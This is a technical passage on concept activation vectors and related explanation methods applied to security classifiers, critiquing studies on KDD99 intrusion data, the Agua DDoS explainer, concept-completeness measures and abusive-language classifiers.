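A CAV can also represent a concept in only one part of an image. Nicolson and colleagues made CAVs from images with stripes only on the left and found that the components for the right side were close to zero, so stripes on the right would hardly affect the sensitivity. They measured this by calculating the length of the CAV's portion at each position in the convolutional network's activation grid, which roughly matches the layout of the image.

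The same calculation works for a text classifier if the analyst uses the vectors of all tokens, because each token has its own block of numbers. If "../" appears in the first 20 tokens of every traversal example, the CAV may provide little information about a traversal at token 200. The [CLS] vector is not divided by token, but it may still carry information about position. Nicolson and colleagues report preliminary evidence of position-dependent CAVs in transformers, the family of networks that includes RoBERTa.

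For [CLS] vectors, the analyst can instead build two sets of examples with the same paths, placed in the first parameter in one set and in a late header in the other. A CAV trained on the first set should also classify the second set accurately. If its accuracy on the second set drops to chance, the CAV represents "traversal near the start", and the analyst should retrain it on examples with mixed positions. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders mostly represented borders at the top of the photograph. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved its accuracy, although the CAV remained somewhat lopsided.

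A position effect can also be a real property of the classifier. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues found high scores for stripes and triangles on the left, but the scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Testing each position separately can therefore be useful to a security team. If traversal raises the score only when it appears in the address, the classifier may miss traversals in headers.

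### Many tests, small effects and unused concepts

An analyst who tests ten concepts for all 21 classes of the HTTP classifier in four layers runs 840 tests. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 42 of them would be significant even if no concept had any effect. Reporting only the most striking results would make the problem worse, because readers couldn't see how many tests weren't significant.

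Nicolson and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01 to reduce false discoveries, but this would still leave about eight among the 840 tests here. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/840, or about 0.00006. A permutation test with 500 shuffles can't reach this value, because the smallest p-value it can give, when no shuffled CAV matches the real one, is about 0.002. The test would need almost 17,000 shuffles per concept and layer. This is feasible with the difference of means, and the same shuffled CAVs can be reused for all 21 classes.

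The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting even one. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first passes Bonferroni, which applies the 0.01 limit to every test. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for shortcuts that a developer will investigate further. For an audit finding that may count against a vendor, it would be better to name a few concepts and layers in advance and apply Bonferroni to those.

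Even in a comparison with random CAVs, enough runs can make a tiny effect statistically significant. Suppose 500 runs give a concept an average score of 0.91, while 500 random CAVs average 0.88, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Welch's t-test, which Nicolson and colleagues used to compare concept CAVs with random ones, gives a t of about 9.5 and a p-value near zero. The concept raises the logit for only three more requests in every hundred than a random direction does. The analyst should report this difference along with the mean sensitivity, and preferably also the change in the class's probability after a step of realistic length along the CAV.

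Good separation of the example sets doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept either. Suppose one coordinate of the [CLS] vector records whether a request asks for a page in French, and the gradient of the Dir-Traversal logit with respect to that coordinate is zero for every request. A linear classifier could separate French requests from the others perfectly, and the CAV would point along that coordinate, but the sensitivity would be zero.

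An inaccurate CAV may still produce convincing TCAV scores, so a convincing pattern of scores doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In the melanoma study, the medical concepts produced similar-looking scores with both kinds of counterexamples, even though many of the linear classifiers trained against random photographs were little better than chance.

### When someone can alter the examples

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* calls the small set of concept examples a "single point of failure". Its experiments on image networks show that subtle changes to these examples can make an irrelevant concept look important or hide one the network relies on, without any change to the network. The choice of counterexamples is another weak point. *Concept activation vectors* shows that someone who controls the resulting direction can raise or lower the TCAV scores for chosen classes.

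This matters in security because attackers write part of the data. If an analyst takes traversal examples from live traffic or a public collection, an attacker may have supplied some of them. A manipulated test could hide a shortcut that the attacker plans to exploit, or lead a developer to retrain a classifier that works properly. The attacker may not need a copy of the classifier, since altered examples designed for one image network also had some effect on others.

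A vendor under audit may also have a motive to influence the result. The auditor should therefore choose both sets of examples, record where each one came from, and keep them where neither the vendor nor outside users can change them. Repeating the test with a second set from an unrelated source helps, because an attacker would have to alter both sets to produce the same false result. A large difference between the two scores could come from tampering or from ordinary differences in the data, so the analyst shouldn't rely on either score until the cause is clear.

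### A checklist for a TCAV score

The order matters, because the later checks mean little if the CAV doesn't represent the concept.

1. Record where the concept examples and counterexamples came from, and keep both sets where outsiders can't change them.
2. Measure the CAV's accuracy on unseen examples, including spellings and positions that the training examples lacked.
3. Compare the CAV with those of related, opposite and irrelevant concepts.
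4. Redraw both sets of examples, and report the spread of the scores and the share of inputs whose sensitivity changes sign.
5. Test several layers and report all the results.
6. Compare the score with those of random CAVs or shuffled labels, and correct for every combination of concept, class and layer tested.
7. State the size of the effect as well as its p-value.
8. Repeat the test with examples from an independent source.

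## Network intrusion records: concepts built from fixed features

Tables of network connections are the easiest security data for a concept test, because each column means the same thing in every row. Researchers tried the test in 2021 and again in 2024 on KDD Cup 1999 (KDD99), a dataset made for a data-mining competition.

### The KDD99 data

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated the underlying traffic in 1998, on a network that imitated a US Air Force base. Each row describes one connection in 41 columns and has a label, either "normal" or the name of an attack. For example, src_bytes is the number of bytes sent by the machine that opened the connection, and dst_bytes is the number sent back. Other columns summarise the surrounding traffic, such as the number of connections to the same machine in the last two seconds. Most researchers use a 494,021-row file that contains about a tenth of the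 training data.

Most rows in this file record one of two attacks. In a smurf attack (280,790 rows), the attacker pings a whole network and forges the victim's address as the sender, so every machine on the network replies to the victim. In a neptune attack (107,201 rows), the attacker starts many connections to a server and never completes them, which uses up the server's capacity. Normal traffic accounts for 97,278 rows, and 20 other types of attack make up the remaining 2%.

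The dataset's age limits what any result on it can show. The smurf attack needs routers that forward one ping to an entire network, and router makers began to switch this off by default around 1999. Operating systems have long had patches against the land attack, which sends a machine packets with its own address as the sender. The data also predate cloud services, smartphones and the encryption of most web traffic.

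KDD99 contains simulated traffic, which tends to be simpler than real traffic, and most of its rows are exact duplicates of others. A classifier can therefore do well on KDD99 by learning quirks of the simulation, and those quirks may then be mistaken for meaningful security concepts in a concept test. A good result shows that a method runs on tabular data, but it is weak evidence about a detector in use today.

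### A concept made from two columns

The 2021 study set out to explain an automated decision to terminate a connection. It defined a concept by a rule on two columns:

`dst_bytes = 0 or src_bytes > 50,000`

The rule covers connections in which the other side sends nothing back and connections in which the opening side sends a lot of data. A flood of unanswered packets meets the first condition and a large upload meets the second, so a CAV trained on both may point somewhere between the directions for the two.

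The study contrasted the concept examples with random sets of 10 rows and repeated the test 100 times. The table shows the TCAV scores and the number of rows each class has in the smaller KDD99 file.

| Class | Rows in the file | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Smurf | 280,790 | 0.97 |
| Land | 21 | 1.00 |
| Neptune | 107,201 | 0.20 |
| Normal | 97,278 | 0.72 |

The scores for smurf and land are consistent with both attacks leaving dst_bytes at 0, but neptune also leaves it at 0 and has the lowest score of the four. The score for land is also based on very few records, which closely resemble one another and so probably have similar gradients. Almost any direction could then give a score near 0 or near 1.

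### Counterexamples that contain the concept

The rule matches 410,439 of the 494,021 rows, or 83%. If the random sets came from the whole file, about eight of the ten "counterexamples" in a typical set had the concept. The chance that all ten had it is 0.83^10, or about 16%, so the linear classifier would have had no true counterexamples in roughly 16 of the 100 repeats.

If 83% of the random rows have the concept, the difference between the mean concept example and the mean random row is, in expectation, only 17% of what it would be if none of them had it. The random variation in a mean of ten rows doesn't shrink in proportion, so the test's signal falls to about a sixth of its strength relative to that variation.

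Even with clean counterexamples, a CAV trained on matching and non-matching rows would largely separate floods from ordinary traffic, whatever role the two byte columns played. Smurf and neptune floods make up about 95% of the rows that match the rule, while at least 89% of the rows that don't match are normal. An analyst can't fix this by comparing smurf rows that match the rule with smurf rows that don't, because all smurf rows match it.

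The rule "many connections in two seconds, few of them completed" could avoid this difficulty, because it describes neptune but excludes smurf and most normal traffic. The analyst could then use busy but successful connections as counterexamples, to test the failed connections separately from the volume. Counting the matching rows before training any CAV takes one query, and here it would have shown that the original rule was too broad.

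### What the scores don't measure

A TCAV score is the share of a class's records for which a small step along the CAV would raise the logit of that class. The 2021 study instead interprets the score as how often the classifier looked at the concept, which would be in 97% of smurf records and only 20% of neptune records. But for most of the other 80% of neptune records, a step along the CAV would presumably lower the logit, which would also be a response to the concept. Neptune's score is 0.30 away from 0.5, while the score for normal traffic is only 0.22 away, so neptune's low score gives no reason to think the concept matters less for neptune than for normal traffic.

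The make-up of the data may explain why neptune scores so low. If the concept examples were a random selection of matching rows, about two thirds of them were smurf. A step along the CAV would then make a neptune record look more like smurf, which could lower the neptune logit even though both attacks meet the rule. The same CAV would raise the smurf logit. An analyst could test this guess by giving the two attacks equal shares of the concept set.

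The score for normal traffic is also awkward for a concept that is supposed to explain why a system cuts connections. In 72% of normal records, a step towards the concept makes the classifier more confident that the connection is normal. The study also tested "availability", the security term for keeping a service reachable, which denial-of-service attacks try to prevent. This concept received the same scores for normal traffic as for smurf. Equal scores are possible in a classifier with many classes because each score concerns a different logit, but they do not help an operator tell an attack from ordinary use.

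### Merging features from SHAP and CIU

Rejimol Robinson and colleagues used the same dataset in 2024 but chose the columns using attributions from SHAP and CIU. They merged the chosen features into concepts and validated the concepts with TCAV. An earlier paper from the group, *XAI for intrusion detection system*, had compared global and local explanations.

Across several sets of experiments, the study found that different concepts can represent an attack and that some portray particular attacks accurately. This lets an engineer choose a combination that makes sense. But six important columns can form 57 combinations of two or more, and if several score high enough to pass for the same attack, the test alone can't show which one the classifier relies on.

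Rejimol Robinson and colleagues treat the TCAV results as proof that the concepts are valid for identifying specific attacks. That seems too strong, because the features were tested on the same classifier that selected them. A better demonstration would show that the merged concepts outperform random combinations of equally common column values and still work on connections from another network.

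Fixed columns make it much easier to turn attributions into concepts than it is with text. Suppose SHAP ranks the connection count and the share of failed connections highest for the neptune attack. An engineer can write a rule on these two columns without collecting alternative spellings or deciding where in the input the concept must appear. Because every row has the same columns in the same order, the neural network's activations also have the same length and layout for every row.

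The study describes concepts in cybersecurity as discrete, which also suits a table. A protocol is one of a few fixed values, and an engineer can turn a count into a yes-or-no condition by setting a threshold. The threshold needs care because a classifier may treat 500 connections quite differently from 100. Editing a column to make a matched counterexample may produce a row describing traffic that could never occur, for example if an engineer lowers the share of failed connections but leaves the connection's own status as "failed".

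The columns in a network intrusion record are close to concepts before the concept test starts. Their designers decided that failed connections in a two-second window were worth counting, and software computed that count from raw packets. A method's success on these columns therefore doesn't show that it could find the same idea in unprocessed text.

### Agua: concepts through a substitute model

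In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second, simpler model to imitate a system that manages networks, and made this model reach its answer through a list of named concepts. One of their three test systems is LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood one target. They ran it on a dataset from 2019, so this evidence is also more recent. The other two systems choose the quality of streamed video and control how fast a sender transmits data over a shared network.

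Agua builds its substitute model in five stages.

1. A large language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts. Software removes near-duplicates, and an operator corrects the list. For DDoS detection, the ten concepts include "high request rates", "protocol anomalies" and "typical application behavior".
2. A language model describes each input in words by filling in a template.
3. A text-embedding model turns the descriptions and the concepts into vectors. The cosine similarity between a description and a concept gives that concept a level of low (up to 0.2), medium (0.2 to 0.6) or high (above 0.6).
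4. A small neural network learns to predict these levels from the original system's internal activations.
5. A linear model learns to reproduce the original system's output from the predicted levels.

Explaining a new input requires only the original system's activations and the two trained parts, without a language model. Each concept level contributes its predicted probability multiplied by its weight in the linear model. For example, if the network predicts "payload anomalies: high" with probability 0.9 and the weight for the class "attack" is 2, the contribution is 1.8. If two other levels contribute 0.5 and −1.0, and the bias is zero, the output for "attack" is 1.3.

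Agua then applies the softmax function to the contributions and scales the results to add up to the predicted probability. With only these three contributions and a probability of 0.95, the displayed values would be about 0.71, 0.19 and 0.04. The concept that counted against an attack now has a small positive value. The display is easy to read, but an operator needs the contributions from before this step to see which concepts opposed the verdict.

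Patel and colleagues compared Agua with TRUSTEE's decision trees on fidelity, the share of unseen inputs for which the substitute model gives the same answer as the original.

| System | TRUSTEE, full tree | TRUSTEE, pruned tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS detection | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Video streaming | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

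The gain for congestion control is large. DDoS detection left little room for improvement, since a fidelity of 0.991 on the 450 test samples corresponds to about four disagreements. Agua's advantage there is that it uses ten named concepts, while TRUSTEE uses a tree of column thresholds. TRUSTEE's full tree for the video system had 195 decision nodes, and the pruned tree still had 61.

High fidelity doesn't prove that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Agua reads the original network's activations, which already contain most of the information behind the verdict, and that information can pass through the 30 numbers that represent ten DDoS concepts at three levels each. A useful control would be to shuffle the concept labels between inputs before training. If fidelity stayed near 1, it would be a poor guide to the quality of the labels. Patel and colleagues found that very small concept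 sets performed about as badly as always predicting the most common output, so the concept layer does restrict the information that passes through it.

The explanations for LUCID show why the concept names need checking. Agua attributed LUCID's benign verdicts mainly to "typical application behavior" and the absence of "payload anomalies". It attributed the detection of SYN floods, called neptune in KDD99, to "payload anomalies" and "protocol anomalies". Protocol anomalies make sense because the attacker never completes the handshake that opens a connection. But a SYN packet normally carries no payload, and an engineer would probably expect "high request rates" to come first. LUCID may have learned to detect the empty packets, or the language model may have used "payload anomalies" loosely when describing them.

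Patel and colleagues also tested whether the concept labels were stable. When they asked the language model to describe the same input several times, each description included over 80% of the five concepts that ranked highest overall. The figure was similar when they added about 5% noise to the input, and close to 90% for the finished explanations. However, chance agreement is high because the concept lists are short. Five concepts picked at random would include, on average, 50% of the top five from the ten DDoS concepts and 63% from the eight congestion control concepts.

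A small comparison with human descriptions gives some direct support for the labels. For 16 inputs, all from video streaming, the language model's descriptions recovered at least 72% of the top five concepts found from the human descriptions, well above the 31% expected by chance with 16 concepts. The comparison did not cover DDoS detection, where operators may disagree more about what counts as an anomaly.

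The congestion-control system's transmission rate fluctuated even when the network was stable, and "rapidly increasing latency" appeared repeatedly in Agua's explanations. Patel and colleagues concluded that the system had too little information about past delays. They added average latency as an input, lengthened its history from 10 steps to 15 and adjusted the training settings. The rate then stayed steady near the link's capacity. The explanations led to a useful repair, but because several things changed at once, the improvement doesn't establish that the diagnosis was right.

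Agua explains its substitute model, which can give the same answers as the original network for different reasons. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to any method that explains a model after training. A CAV test uses the original network's gradients, so it could complement Agua. An analyst could use the flows that Agua labels "high request rates" as concept examples and test whether LUCID's attack logit rises along the resulting concept vector.

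### How much of the network a concept set covers

Agua assumes that its list of concepts is adequate, and high fidelity alone can't confirm this. An older definition calls a set of concepts complete if a classifier that sees only the concepts can reproduce the original predictions, which is close to what Agua's fidelity measures. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (2026), instead ask how much of the variation in a model's internal representations lies in the directions of its concepts. Their completeness ratio is:

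`κ = variance of the representations after projection onto the concept directions / total variance`

The projection keeps only the part of each representation that a combination of the concept vectors can express. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1. The CAV (0.6, 0.8) captures a variance of 0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.88 out of 10, so κ is 0.39. Adding any second CAV that isn't parallel to the first raises κ to 1, because the two vectors together can express every point in the plane.

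Shapley values then divide κ among the concepts by the same rule as in SHAP, with the concepts as players and κ as the payoff. For example, "protocol anomalies" might cover 8% of the variance alone, "payload anomalies" 6%, and both together 10%. Protocol anomalies add 8 points if they come first and 4 if they come second, an average of 6. Payload anomalies add 6 points first or 2 second, an average of 4. The two values sum to 10, and neither concept gets full credit for the part they share.

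Niedermayer and colleagues applied the measure to Agua's three concept sets, with 5,000 inputs for each. They also computed significant-component completeness, which is described below. The paper's chart and text give different values for it, so the table shows both.

| System | Concepts | Completeness ratio κ | Significant-component completeness, chart | Significant-component completeness, text |
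|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 16 | 13.33% | 63.65% | 57.74% |
| Congestion control | 8 | 8.65% | 75.73% | 75.79% |
| DDoS detection | 10 | 12.67% | 57.95% | 62.89% |

The ten DDoS concepts cover only about 13% of the variance in the representations, which have 3,096 dimensions. Ten random directions would cover about 0.3% on average (10/3,096), so the concepts cover roughly 40 times as much as chance. A fairer comparison would be with the most variance that any ten directions could cover, since no ten concepts can exceed that.

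Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low ratios to the number of dimensions. In artificial data with known concepts and no noise, κ matched the true value exactly. It fell as they added noise and, at a fixed noise level, as they added dimensions. They therefore keep only the components along which the representations vary most, project the concepts onto them, and look for the largest share of the total variance at which the concepts still cover everything that remains. This share is about 76% for congestion control, which they classify as substantial completeness. The other two systems fall in their moderate range of 50% to 70%, whichever value is right.

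This second measure gives almost no information about the concepts. Ten vectors can express every point in a space of ten or fewer dimensions unless some of them happen to be redundant, just as two vectors did in the plane. The ten DDoS concepts therefore reach 100% when ten or fewer components remain and fall short when there are more. Apart from a small numerical tolerance, the result is the share of variance in the ten largest components, and ten random vectors would get the same result. Congestion control scores highest because its representations vary mostly in a few directions, so its score is not evidence that its eight concepts are better chosen.

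It is also unclear which representations the study measured. It reports 3,096 dimensions for all three systems, although they are different networks built for different tasks. OpenAI's large text-embedding model, which Agua uses to compare descriptions with concepts, produces vectors of nearly that size (3,072), so the study may have measured the embeddings of Agua's written descriptions. If so, the ratio for DDoS detection would show how well ten concept names cover the wording of those descriptions, and the study would not have examined LUCID's own activations.

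Variance is an imperfect guide to importance. In the two-number example, a classifier's decisions could depend entirely on the number with a variance of 1. A concept that matched this number exactly would have a ratio of only 0.1, even though it would explain every decision. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can miss features that vary little but decide the output, and they suggest adding gradient-based attributions. The difference between variance and importance also explains how Agua can imitate LUCID almost perfectly with concepts that cover an eighth of the variance, since telling attacks from benign traffic may take very little of it.

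The same caution applies to the Shapley values, which the study reports as rankings without numbers. With all components included, "low-and-slow attack indicators" ranked first for DDoS detection, although such attacks are less common than floods. With only the largest components included, "high request rates", "geographic irregularities" and "typical application behavior" rose in the DDoS ranking, and "increasing packet loss" and "rapidly increasing latency" rose in the ranking for congestion control. Niedermayer and colleagues take agreement with established network rules as support for the ranking based on the largest components, but note that there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

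These rankings measure something different from Agua's explanations, which rank payload and protocol anomalies first for SYN floods. A concept may vary widely between connections without affecting the verdict, and geographic irregularities could be an example. To test this, an engineer could compute κ on LUCID's own activations and check each high-ranking concept against the gradient of the attack logit.

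## Abusive-language classifiers: testing concepts on one vector per text

Online comments have no columns, and two comments that attack the same group may have no words in common. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers in Canada still ran three concept tests on abusive-language classifiers. To handle varying text lengths, they compared only [CLS] vectors, which are the same size for every text.

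### What one vector per text makes easy and what it hides

With one vector per text, an analyst doesn't have to line up words or pad short examples, but the vector doesn't show which words produced it. If a step towards "explicit abuse" raises the abuse logit, the classifier may recognise insults in general or react to a few swear words that occur in most of the examples. Tests on individual token vectors could help tell these apart, but the analyst would again have to deal with texts of different lengths.

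The three studies built their CAVs in different ways. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, first tried the usual linear classifier, but could not reproduce its results because they depended so heavily on the choice of random texts. They instead averaged the [CLS] vectors of five randomly drawn concept examples, and did this 1,000 times. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, averaged 50 examples at a time and made 100 CAVs per concept. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, went back to linear classifiers, training each on 50 concept examples and 200 random texts. They don't state how many CAVs they made.

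The average is steadier partly because it uses no counterexamples, but this also changes what the CAV represents:

`average of concept examples = average of ordinary texts + difference between the two averages`

Only the difference of means is specific to the concept; the rest of the plain average is shared with ordinary texts. Suppose the shared part changes the abuse logit at a rate of −1.0 and the difference changes it at +0.6. The sensitivity to the plain average is then −0.4, even though the concept itself raises the logit. If this holds for every input, the TCAV score is 0 with the plain average and 1 with the difference of means.

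The published scores fit this explanation. In both 2022 studies, concepts made from random tweets scored 0.00 for every classifier and label, presumably because a step towards the average tweet, which is harmless, lowers the abuse logit almost everywhere. With the linear classifiers of 2023, random concepts scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A score of 0 in the 2022 studies is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a concept. Later methods such as FastCAV, from Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtract the ordinary part. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which tests whether language models explain their own classifications faithfully, also does this by using the difference of means.

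### Explicit and implicit racism during the pandemic

In the first study, Nejadgholi and colleagues asked why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian racism that came with it. They call abuse explicit if it contains insults, rudeness or profanity that a reader can recognise without knowing about the pandemic. Readers need that knowledge to recognise implicit abuse, such as a tweet that insists on the name "wuhanvirus".

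The researchers used two general pre-pandemic datasets, Wiki (comments by Wikipedia editors) and Founta (tweets), and two sets of pandemic tweets, COVID-HATE and East-Asian Prejudice. They labelled 85% of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE as explicit, but 8% of those in a sample from East-Asian Prejudice. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on each dataset and a fifth classifier on Wiki's explicit abuse alone. For the concept test, they chose 100 tweets for each of six concepts and used 2,000 random tweets as inputs.

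The next table lists the classifiers' performance alongside their concept scores. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random abusive text above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags. "EA" stands for East-Asian Prejudice and "CH" for COVID-HATE.

| Training data | AUC on EA | AUC on CH | Recall on EA | Recall on CH | TCAV, explicit | TCAV, implicit (EA tweets) | TCAV, implicit (CH tweets) |
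|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Wiki, explicit only | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Founta | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EA | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CH | 0.86 | – | 0.66 | – | – | 0.35 | – |

Performance on the new data independently supports the concept scores. The Wiki and Founta classifiers found about three quarters of the abuse in the mostly explicit dataset but less than a quarter in the mostly implicit one. Only the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice had a high concept score for implicit abuse, and it also performed best on the mostly implicit dataset.

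Nejadgholi and colleagues class the CH classifier as insensitive to implicit abuse, yet it reached an AUC of 0.86 on the implicit dataset, far above the general classifiers. Shared vocabulary may explain this. Half of the 100 most frequent words in the hateful tweets of the two pandemic datasets were the same, including "chinavirus" and "wuhan", whereas Wiki and East-Asian Prejudice shared only 15. A classifier may therefore generalise through familiar words even when its concept score is low.

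The line between "sensitive" and "insensitive" is also unclear. Nejadgholi and colleagues report a t-test with a threshold of 0.001 and treat the Wiki classifier's score of 0.32 for implicit abuse as not significantly different from the random score of 0.00. But with 1,000 scores and a standard deviation of 0.44, an ordinary t-test would give a t of about 23. That value would overstate the evidence because the 1,000 CAVs reuse the same 100 tweets, but the published classification still doesn't follow from the test as they describe it.

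The means also need to be read alongside their standard deviations. For general hate, the Founta classifier had a mean score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is 0.49, so most of the individual scores must have been near 0 or 1. The mean therefore mainly reflects how often five randomly chosen examples produced a direction that raises the logit for nearly every tweet, rather than the share of tweets for which a typical CAV raised it.

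### The Degree of Explicitness

Nejadgholi and colleagues turned the concept test into a measure for single texts, which they call the Degree of Explicitness. They average the vector of a new text, r(new), with the vectors of two examples of explicit abuse:

`v = (r₁ + r₂ + r(new)) / 3`

They compute the TCAV score of v, repeat this with other random pairs of examples, and take the mean. An explicitly abusive text should keep the score close to 1, and a less explicit one should lower it. Suppose that, for one input, the two explicit examples each contribute a sensitivity of 0.4. A new text that contributes −0.2 leaves the total positive, at 0.6, but one that contributes −1.0 brings it down to −0.2.

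Harmless texts also lower the score, so the measure can't separate them from implicit abuse. In the pandemic data, the classifier labelled low-scoring texts harmless and high-scoring texts abusive, whether or not those labels were correct. The measure therefore seems to follow the classifier's predictions quite closely, and sorting texts by predicted probability of abuse might give a similar ranking with much less work. Nejadgholi and colleagues compared the measure only with the classifier's confidence, which can be equally high for "harmless" and "abusive" predictions.

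They used the measure to choose more training data for the Wiki classifier from the 16,000 training tweets in East-Asian Prejudice. The table shows the best result for each way of choosing tweets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are abusive.

| Tweets added to Wiki | AUC on EA | F1 on EA | F1 on Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest explicitness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
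| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement on unseen tweets is useful evidence that the measure finds informative examples. It came mostly from higher recall, with some loss of precision, which suits a service where human moderators review every flagged post. But Nejadgholi and colleagues chose the number of added tweets using the same test set, and they didn't compare the result with that of adding 3,000 random tweets. A classifier trained on the 16,000 tweets alone reached an AUC of 0.94, so mixing datasets with different definitions of abuse probably caused part of the difficulty.

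Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *KTCR*. They used the Degree of Explicitness to select implicit examples, trained a large "teacher" model on them, and used CAVs to guide a smaller model. Their best AUC on East-Asian Prejudice was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the 2022 method, but it was also 0.81 before they balanced the numbers of hateful and harmless examples, so the balancing may account for the gain. With balancing, F1 on Wiki fell to 0.76. The stated training objective is also puzzling, because it penalises alignment between the gradient and the CAV, although the aim is to make the model more sensitive to the concept.

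### Sentiment and identity terms

The second study tested whether a toxicity classifier treats the same sentiment differently depending on which group the sentiment is about. Nejadgholi and colleagues call a classifier procedurally unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. Most fairness tests compare outcomes, such as error rates, and need labelled data for every group.

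Sentiment is a good test concept because it is related to toxicity but does not determine it. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive, while "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult that contains a positive word. The classifier was a public RoBERTa model trained on more than 1.8 million news comments. Its developers had adjusted the training to reduce bias against groups named in comments.

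Nejadgholi and colleagues generated the concept examples from a template, "They are ...", filled with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment. Using a template avoids the unrelated topics and usernames found in real tweets. They also appended the sentences to random tweets and measured the average change in the predicted probability. The table gives both results for the labels Toxicity and Insult.

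| Words in the template | TCAV, Toxicity | Change in probability, Toxicity | TCAV, Insult | Change in probability, Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Profanity | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Very negative and very positive mixed | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

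The appended sentences are good independent evidence because they change the text and don't rely on a CAV. Wherever the concept score was high, the probability also rose noticeably. Neutral and positive words scored low, so the sentence pattern alone doesn't produce a high score.

The mixed set raised the probability about as much as the negative words did, but its TCAV scores were close to zero. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that TCAV scores reflect whether a concept is coherent. Cancellation could also explain the low scores. The sensitivity to an averaged vector is the average of the sensitivities to its examples, so very positive sentences that lower the logit can offset very negative ones that raise it. The probability wouldn't show this, because a harmless tweet's toxicity probability is already near zero and can't fall much further.

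They then replaced "They" with the names of seven groups. The next table shows six of these and the comparison phrase "These people".

| Subject | Toxicity, very negative | Toxicity, neutral | Toxicity, very positive | Identity Attack, very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.30 |
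| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Even strong praise of Black people, gay people and, to a lesser extent, Muslims moved the classifier towards "toxic". Sentences about disabled people, however, got low scores for most labels even when the words were negative. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest adding positive comments about the first three groups and very negative comments about disabled people to the training data, but they did not test this.

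The evidence for these group differences is weaker than for sentiment, because the study doesn't report probability changes for sentences that name a group. The effect behind a score of 0.93 could therefore be too small to change any decision. Nejadgholi and colleagues also write that "Black people are wonderful" would make the label Insult more likely, although their score for very positive words on that label is 0. Appending the group sentences to ordinary tweets would easily settle both points. The results also come from a single grammatical pattern, so they may not hold for praise in other forms.

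### Is negative emotion enough for the label "abusive"?

A classifier can rely too heavily on a relevant concept. Negative emotion, for example, often accompanies abuse, but people also express it when they describe abuse they have suffered. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text that has the concept has the label. Nejadgholi and colleagues use the term false global sufficiency for cases where a classifier learns such a rule although it doesn't hold in reality.

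They compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, named Jigsaw, Civil and TweetEval after their training data. As an independent check, they used a challenge set of 140 hateful and 140 harmless sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors. A hateful sentence might call a group disgusting, while a harmless one might tell somebody to stop calling the group disgusting. A classifier that ignores context gives both kinds a similar probability of abuse.

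To avoid favouring one decision threshold, they plotted accuracy against every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the area under the curve from 1. For a set with equal numbers of both kinds, this reduces to a simple formula:

`False_Suff = ½ − ½ × (mean probability for abusive texts − mean probability for harmless texts)`

Perfect separation gives a score of 0, and equal means give 0.5. But a classifier that assigned a probability of 0.1 to every sentence would get 0.5 without relying on negative emotion. The measure therefore indicates overreliance only if the harmless sentences also receive high probabilities, as they did for all three classifiers across a wide range of thresholds.

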